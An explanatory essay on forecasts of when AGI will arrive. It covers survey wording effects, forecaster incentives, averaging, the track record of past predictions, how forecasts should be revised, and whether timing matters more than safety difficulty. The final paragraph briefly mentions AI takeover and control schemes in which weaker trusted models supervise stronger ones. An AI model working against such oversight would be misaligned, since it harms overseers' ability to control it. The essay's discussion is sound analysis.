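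Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers, but suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of more obstacles than someone asked about "every task". People may also have assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or answered about when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake in their summary of the survey for RAND, which describes the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment, although its wording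 rules that out.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and named the year by which the chance would reach each one. Their median for every task was 17 years away. The other half received fixed periods, such as ten or twenty years, and gave the probabilities. Their median was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had no evidence that either version was more accurate, so they weighted both equally, and the published date of 2047 falls between the two medians.

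If researchers had already formed a timeline, the two versions should have produced similar answers. The difference suggests that many worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind. Some of their answers are also hard to reconcile. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027, but 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The first figure comes from an average and the second from a median, which may explain part of the mismatch.

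The change between surveys is more informative than the dates, because the wording stayed the same. The combined median for every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, about 14 months later. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but researchers from the two original venues answered much like everyone else. Even the half of the 2023 respondents whose wording led to later dates gave 34 years from the survey, compared with 37 for the whole 2022 survey.

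The researchers also disagreed with one another more than they seem to have realized. Some expected machines to beat people at every task within a few years and others expected it to take centuries, but only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher. Respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected the milestone 11 years earlier than the rest.

A newer round of the survey was held in 2024, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the organization behind it. In October 2025, the *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

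### Different questions on different days

The 2026 estimates also use different definitions of AGI. To test for AGI, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could meet Metaculus's four conditions and still fail that test. If Hassabis's estimate of two to three years is for a system that could pass it, he is much more optimistic than the Metaculus forecasters, even though his dates are close to theirs.

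The LEAP question adds its own delay, because it counts AGI as having arrived only once most panelists agree that it exists. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2045, and expects colleagues to take three years to accept it, should answer 2048. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had objected that, for an earlier question, panelists had to predict what other panelists would say instead of what would happen. The institute revised its account of that question, but its AGI question has a similar form. This form does have an advantage, because somebody has to judge whether AGI has arrived and the panel can do so by voting.

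The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nobody knows how far the panel would have moved its AGI date if asked again in December. Between February and December, the Metaculus forecasters, who can update at any time, moved their median to a date about three years earlier.

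That median has moved in both directions. In 2020 it was 50 years away, and by early 2025 it had fallen to about 2031. It was 2033 in early 2026 and 2030 by December. FutureSearch found similar changes among named forecasters when it compared their dates for the automation of most purely cognitive work, although it acknowledges that some used rather different definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

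FutureSearch concludes that forecasters should never be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If they expect to say 2030 next spring, they already have the evidence for it and should say 2030 now. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that people move too little each time, although several surprising developments in a row would produce the same pattern. Mowshowitz thought many of the changes in November 2026 were late corrections of this kind.

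Estimates given as a number of years can also seem to change more than they do. Early in 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile that Kanchwala summarizes. Counted from February, that means February 2029 to February 2031. His later estimate of two to three years, counted from October, means October 2028 to October 2029. The upper end of his range fell by two years, but the latest date moved only 16 months earlier because eight months had passed. Other outlets quote longer ranges from him early that year, so he may have changed his mind more than this.

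Assumptions about a slowdown have the most effect on estimates for the next year or two. Christiano's one-in-three estimate applies only if developers continue at full speed, and he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security. A forecaster who agrees with him about the technology, but sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out superintelligence within the year, has an overall probability of 20%. That forecaster should enter 20% on Metaculus but might well mention one in three in a conversation with Patel.

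### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the same milestone

Patel compares Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Patel had expected a debate, but reports that the two agreed this was not a huge difference. The dates he gives for them are more than a decade apart, but they are for different milestones. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

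A moderate difference in probability can produce a large difference between medians. Suppose that Erdil's full automation means the same thing as this milestone, and that AI can reach it before 2029 only through an intelligence explosion. To have a median of 2040, he must then give AI a 37.5% chance of reaching it by 2040 if no explosion comes before 2029, because

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50.

If he raised only his probability of an early explosion, from 20% to 55%, his chance by 2040 would be

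0.55 + 0.45 × 0.375 = 0.72,

and his median would move from 2040 to before 2029. So 35 percentage points on one question could account for the entire gap, even if the two agreed about everything that would happen without an early explosion. Full automation may also include physical work, in which case some of the gap comes from the definition.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI could keep improving itself, without more computing power or real-world data, for long enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Researchers call this a software-only singularity. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once progress accelerates.

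Patel's essay argues for Kokotajlo's side. AI has become extremely good at solving well-specified mathematical problems, but the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept is often worth more to them than a long list of proofs. An AI company mainly wants cheaper training and smarter models, and can use a trick that nobody understands. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which was introduced in 2017. Many researchers had already noticed that its central mechanism was useful, and one of Patel's friends in the field thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining known ideas.

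This is a good reason to expect AI to be useful in research before it has great scientific imagination. It is a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because checking a proof takes little computation, while testing a training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. The models in Epoch AI's test fell far short on a research problem of this kind.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what the essay describes. Patel still thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and notes that he has long argued that these models are held back by their poor ability to learn. Erdil expects rapid progress, and thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

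Other disagreements become very small when people discuss the same milestone. Mowshowitz says he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about a SAR in 2027, which he puts at under 50% "but not so far under". Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. Their estimates may be only ten percentage points apart.

### Selection and incentives

80,000 Hours compares several groups of forecasters and finds a different weakness in each. The heads of AI companies see unreleased models before anyone else, but predicting early dates helps them raise money, and people who doubt that AGI is near seldom start companies to build it. AI researchers understand the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting, but mostly political events a year or two ahead, and many know little about AI. Metaculus forecasters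 seem to be unusually interested in AI.

Forecasts may depend heavily on who makes them, even among superforecasters. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters estimated a 25% chance that AGI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had followed AI much more closely, estimated a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition. Some of the difference comes from timing, because ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts and Samotsvety had itself given later dates in 2022.

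People who volunteer for a survey about AI progress also tend to expect more of it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had given 2047, but for all tasks, including physical ones. The later survey also came after two more years of AI progress, so selection explains only part of the 17-year difference. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as those who expected it later, so their scores gave no reason to trust either group more.

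Even Erdil, whose dates are the latest of any named person in the table, gives much earlier dates than the LEAP experts. Their 25% chance by 2039 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, the same probability that Erdil gives to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The LEAP milestone is in some ways harder to meet, but that hardly explains a ten-year gap. The people a podcaster invites to discuss superintelligence, and those who write long essays about it, are not a random sample of experts.

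Financial interests explain less about individual forecasts than they might seem to. Hassabis expects AGI by about 2029, while Erdil, who works for the same company, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organization often reach very different conclusions. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and wants AI companies to stop some of their most valuable work, although he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Forecasters outside the companies have interests too. *AI 2027* will look prescient if superhuman AI arrives in 2027, but its team still published later dates during 2025. A professor who has written skeptical articles for years would also find it embarrassing to change sides.

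An incentive to be optimistic is a reason to give a forecast less weight, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Company heads profit from optimism, yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they were only slightly too optimistic in the 18 months to October 2026, while nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. A reader who ignored them because of their incentives would have done badly over that period.

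### Whether to average

Averaging the dates in the table would give a meaningless number, since a SAR in 2027 and a panel vote in 2050 are different events. Even for a single milestone, a few very late answers can distort the mean. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that let experts choose any year up to 5000, or "never". The median answer for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Nobody could choose a year before 2012, so early answers couldn't offset the very late ones. If 99 people say 2040 and one says 5000, the mean is almost 2070.

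Averaging forecasters' probabilities works better than averaging their medians. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, with a median of 2028, and another gives it a 10% chance by 2030, with a median of 2060. The average of their medians is 2044. But the average of their probabilities for 2030 is 50%, so the median of their combined forecast is 2030. Grace and colleagues combined their respondents' forecasts by averaging probabilities. Neither method can correct for respondents misunderstanding the question.

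Averages are useful when people make different mistakes, which then partly cancel out. If all forecasts are equally unreliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the typical error of an average of n forecasts is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times that of a single forecast. For six independent forecasts this is 0.41, so averaging removes 59% of the error. If ρ is 0.8, it is 0.91, and averaging removes only 9%.

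The forecasts of November 2026 were far from independent. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano all relied on METR's assessment. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of his essay. Mowshowitz gave his own forecast while reviewing the new ones from all three. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had begun to shorten his timeline the week before, wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview had led him to shorten it further. They may all have been right to react, since good evidence ought to persuade many people at once. But if METR overestimated the acceleration, all their dates are too early, and the average would be wrong by nearly as much as any one of them. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move toward earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and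 models of computing power. That is true only to the extent that these methods use different evidence, and people who answer surveys and trade in markets also read about the models.

When forecasters are predicting the same milestone, an average of their estimates can still help someone who has to act and has no reason to prefer one of them. Averaging Erdil's 20% with 50% for Kokotajlo gives a 35% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, though neither of them believes that number. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an airplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say will not, where a sensible passenger would not wait for the experts to agree before deciding whether to board.

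## How earlier forecasts fared

A good record would be a reason to trust one forecaster's date for AGI over another's, but until AGI arrives, a forecast can be proved too early but not too late. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and that in 2000 a group of forecasters named years spread evenly from 2001 to 2079. Their forecasts are unbiased on average, yet by the end of 2026 about a third of them will have been proved wrong, all for being too early. On most definitions of AGI, every forecast whose date has passed has been wrong, but this would be true whether forecasters were too optimistic, too pessimistic or about right.

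Forecasts of smaller things, such as a test score or a company's revenue, can be checked within months and may prove too high or too low. In 2025 and 2026, most were too low.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources. He found that optimism about AGI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate that optimism.

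Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In the same talk he expected machines to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future", which is too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same vagueness in many old long-range forecasts. Simon's most quoted prediction, from 1960, is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But he was discussing which jobs people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it isn't clear that he meant anything like AGI.

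I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, made more precise forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and in 1970 he guessed that a machine far beyond any human would come in 1994, give or take ten years. His central guesses were 20, 16 and 24 years away.

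Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a much more extreme prediction to him, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways too, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and describing the robot Shakey as ready to explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who put the wait at four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981.

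Other researchers at the time were more cautious. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first two groups were too early, but the third could still be right.

### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known study of these forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance if there was one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

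The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and pointed out that people seldom become good at a task when they get no feedback on it. They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

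The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the two had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agree. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil, Good and several others were therefore in both groups, depending on whether they had given an argument that day. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's actual background:

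| Who predicted | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts differ considerably, although each group is small. People who chose to work on AGI gave the earliest dates. They may know more, or they may have entered the field because they already expected AGI soon. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that this kind of selection shifts median dates by around two decades, while the difference between voluntary public statements and surveys accounts for less than one decade.

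The cluster at around twenty years is also weaker evidence of a shared habit than it looks. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a collection like this one came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Researchers have not always said twenty years, either. When 123 people at a 2006 Dartmouth conference voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, only 7% said within 25 years, while 41% said more than 50 and another 41% said never.

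### A 2012 survey, brought up to date

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The respondents included participants in two conferences on AGI and one on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and some of the most cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom asked them when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming no major disruption to science. This is an easier standard than most definitions of AGI.

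The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 2040 for the 50% date, and the most cited researchers gave 2050. For the 90% date, 28 respondents (16.5%) answered "never".

Someone who held the median forecast, with the probability spread evenly between its dates, would have given the machine about a 19% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it had not arrived by then, the forecast would hardly have failed, because it gave that outcome an 81% chance. Removing the probability assigned to the years that have passed and scaling up the rest moves the median from 2040 to about 2048. Anyone whose date at the end of 2026 was earlier than that must have based it on AI's progress since the survey, or have disagreed with the survey from the start.

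One leading company's AGI forecast was close to its target date. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic could meet that date with an unreleased model, and outsiders might then be unable to tell.

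### Forecasts that could be scored

Superforecasters and subject experts, 169 in all, took part in a 2022 forecasting tournament whose questions included AI's results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the four results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

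Another group did much better on AI. Epoch AI reports on 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
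| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on three of the five tests, but revenue was almost twice what they forecast, partly because their starting figure for it was out of date.

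Todd looked at forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Company heads were the most accurate, though he found that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. His own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

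Forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its model's proof for one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, and AI helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, two months later. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on output or employment so soon, and Todd thinks they were right.

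Todd's main explanation is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He and others often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. That single misjudgment would have made dozens of forecasts too low, so the 18 months are closer to one test of these forecasters than to dozens of independent tests.

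Cotra, who had come third of the 421 in the 2025 contest, made the same mistake in January 2026. She expected the longest 50% time horizon (the length of task that AI completes half the time) to be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. After METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, she wrote on 5 March that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was about a working week, so her first forecast was too low and her second may be too high, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

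The LEAP panel's forecast became outdated even faster, since AI had almost reached the experts' figure for the end of 2026 before the survey closed in May. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If 80% horizons were still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's November figure implies an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours, so AI had reached eight hours or was very close.

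People who underestimated all this need not bring their AGI dates forward. Epoch AI points out that some forecasters, including Ege Erdil, expect AGI late because they think test scores are weak evidence about it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. The tournament also included a question closer to AGI, which resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists.

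### *AI 2027* at three-quarters speed

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario with numerical predictions, which makes it unusually easy to check. The project grades it by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's pace. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year's worth of its events would take about 18 months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) graded the scenario's forecasts in February 2026. The grade depends on how one combines the figures, and averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

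In August, the AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from the method, since the group had dropped its mid-2025 test predictions, including the one for SWE-Bench. The group also recorded a clear miss on the scenario's prediction that China would bring its AI companies together in a single national effort in mid-2026. Nothing like that seemed to have happened.

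The speed-up from AI in AI research was well behind the scenario in both gradings, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up. Three months after the August grading, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Because the speed-up is so hard to measure, the pace calculated from it can change from slow to fast without any sudden change in AI.

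### Kokotajlo's medians

Daniel Kokotajlo has published his median forecast more often than almost anyone. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects his statements up to January 2026. The last three rows come from the group's later updates.

| When | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2029 | AGI, not defined |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Same |
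| November 2023 | 2027 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2024 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | TED-AI |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | SAR, at full speed |
| November 2026 | 2027 | SAR, with no substantial deliberate slowdown |

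Some of these changes come from forecasting a different milestone. A SAR should arrive before a TED-AI, so the half-year difference between the April and August forecasts does not show that Kokotajlo had become more optimistic. The August and November forecasts are for the same milestone, so the difference between them does reflect a change in his view.

Several newspapers misreported the January figures. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. But 2027 had been the most likely single year, not the median. The group also says reporters took the new dates from a website set to Lifland's estimates. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

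In 2025 he moved his forecast later, partly because progress seemed slower than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group attributed much of this change to expecting less help from AI in AI research. Eleven months later, METR's assessment of how much AI helps with that research surprised the group.

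### When changing a forecast is a fault

New evidence should change a forecast, so many revisions do not by themselves show bad judgment. FutureSearch argued that the fault lies in changes the forecaster could have predicted. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, including a 5% chance that it arrives in the coming year. If it does arrive, the probability becomes 100%. If it does not, and nothing else is learned, the probability must become x, where

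0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × x = 20%, so x = 15.8%.

A forecaster who sees a 5% chance of AGI arriving in the next year should expect, 19 times out of 20, to lower their probability that it arrives by a fixed later date. This is reasonable because the small chance of a jump to 100% balances the likely fall. If they would say 20% next year after no arrival, they should say 24% now. Median dates don't have to balance in this way. They can reasonably move later after every year without AGI, as they do in Davidson's prior.

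A forecaster can also revise a forecast by too much. If the forecast starts at probability p and the question eventually resolves, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For a forecast that starts at 20%, that is 0.16. A single move from 20% to 60% already adds 0.16, so a person who regularly swings between the two is overreacting to the news.

A forecaster who revises too little each time tends to keep moving in the same direction. Lifland's AGI median was 2060 in 2021 and then moved earlier five times in a row, reaching 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. This suggests he was revising too slowly, and he said in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests. But his median then moved later during 2025, and his dates moved earlier again in 2026.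 Kokotajlo and colleagues began their April 2026 update by reminding readers that they had promised to revise their forecasts in both directions.

### Always twenty years away

An old joke says that AGI is always twenty years away. Someone who said so in 1960, 1980, 2000 and 2020 sounds foolish, but could have been perfectly coherent. If AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year, the chance that it has still not arrived after m years is (1 − h)^m. The median wait is the m that makes this one half:

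m = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − h), which is about ln 2 ÷ h when h is small.

If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the median wait is about ln 2, or 0.69, divided by that chance. A yearly chance of 3.5% gives a median wait of about 20 years, and a chance of 7% gives about 10. The median remaining wait is the same however long people have already waited.

A coherent forecast can still be wrong. If the chance of AGI arriving were 3.5% each year, the chance of seventy years passing without it would be only about 8%. A forecaster who was unsure of the yearly chance should have lowered their estimate as more years passed without AGI, and so predicted longer and longer waits. They should have kept saying "twenty years" only if they saw enough signs of progress to offset the years without AGI.

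The joke does not fit recent forecasts well. Metaculus's median forecast put AGI 50 years away in 2020 and less than four years away in December 2026. If forecasters had kept assuming the same chance of AGI each year, the wait would not have shrunk, so they must have come to think that the yearly chance was much higher or was rising.

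## Whether timing is the most uncertain and most important variable

People preparing for AGI don't know when it will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, how fast AI will improve after the first AGI, or who will control it. Timing could be the most uncertain of these without being the most important, and vice versa.

### Comparing years with probabilities

In late 2026, informed people's estimates of when artificial general intelligence would arrive differed by decades. They also disagree about the other unknowns, but years and probabilities have no common scale, so a spread of 30 years can't be compared with a spread of probabilities from 10% to 90%.

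Timing and another unknown become comparable once someone has a decision to make, because that person can ask how much each one changes the best choice or the expected result.

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two safety programs. The fast program improves the safeguards on existing AI systems. It is worth 10 units of benefit if AGI arrives within three years and 4 if it arrives later. The slow program trains new researchers, and is worth 0 if AGI arrives within three years and 12 if it arrives later. If p is the chance of early arrival, the programs are equally good when

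10p + 4(1 − p) = 12(1 − p), so p = 8/18, or about 44%.

| Chance of AGI within three years | Fast program | Slow program | Value of knowing the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

If the chance of AGI within three years is 40%, the foundation should choose the slow program, with an expected value of 7.2 units. If it could learn beforehand whether AGI would arrive in that time, it would have a 40% chance of choosing the fast program and getting 10 units, and a 60% chance of choosing the slow one and getting 12. The average is 11.2, so knowing the timing is worth 4 units. Nobody can supply that knowledge, and a slightly better forecast may be worth nothing. If a study could only move the foundation's estimate from 40% to 37% or 43%, the foundation would fund the slow program anyway.

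Two forecasters who give early arrival a 5% and a 40% chance would both choose the slow program, so they don't need to settle their large disagreement. Two who give it a 42% and a 47% chance would choose different programs, but by their own figures each would lose less than half a unit by accepting the other's choice.

Elmore (2025), who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe has been too high and too close for years, so she sees no reason to change her work in response to most new forecasts. She accepts that people with other plans may need a good estimate of the date, but suspects that plans that depend on every small update are too fragile to be worth pursuing.

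The same test can compare timing with the difficulty of making AGI safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI is so hard to make safe that both programs are useless, and a 50% chance that they are worth double the figures above. The averages stay the same. At a 40% chance of early arrival, the slow program's expected value is 14.4 if safety is achievable and 0 if it isn't. That difference is larger than the one timing makes, since the program is worth 12 if AGI arrives late and 0 if it arrives early. But learning whether safety is achievable would be worth nothing to the foundation, because it has no better option than the slow program in either case.

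The foundation might also have a third option, a campaign to ban AGI, which would be worth 6 units whatever happens. If it learned that safety work was useless, it could switch to the campaign, so knowing the difficulty would be worth 3 units. Knowing the timing would still be worth 4. Which unknown counts as the most uncertain therefore depends on what the decision-maker can do, and on whether the test is a change in the result or in the choice.

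### What the date decides

The argument that timing is important starts from how much the world could change before AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, governments and most industries still make limited use of AI, no binding international agreement covers it, and the US government has made no major investment in safety research. In the other two, researchers have had eight or eighteen more years to develop safety methods, perhaps with AI's help, and governments have had the same extra time to prepare.

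Governments may need that time. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the leading companies' code. A law that took four years to pass could easily cover systems that nobody used any more.

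The date also affects who will be in charge. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. Ord adds that by 2035 the collapse of an investment bubble may have removed today's leading AI companies, and American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. MacAskill puts the chance that the US reaches AGI before China at 95% if it arrives in 2027, 80% if in 2035, and 50% if in 2045.

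Some work can help only if AGI comes late. A new research field takes years to become useful. Helping a politician win a state office does little for AI policy unless that politician has time to rise to a more powerful office.

### Difficulty, speed and control

All this makes timing important, but it doesn't show that timing matters more than the other unknowns. If researchers need one more year to learn how to make AGI safe, they will be ready whether it arrives in 2030 or 2040. If they need fifty, both dates are too early. The difference between 2030 and 2040 affects whether they are ready only if they need something in between, such as eight years.

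The speed of progress after AGI matters in a similar way. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, governments can write many of the necessary laws after AGI arrives. If it takes three months, they will have to rely on whatever they have ready. MacAskill and Taylor also point out that the most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, which works less well when capabilities rise quickly.

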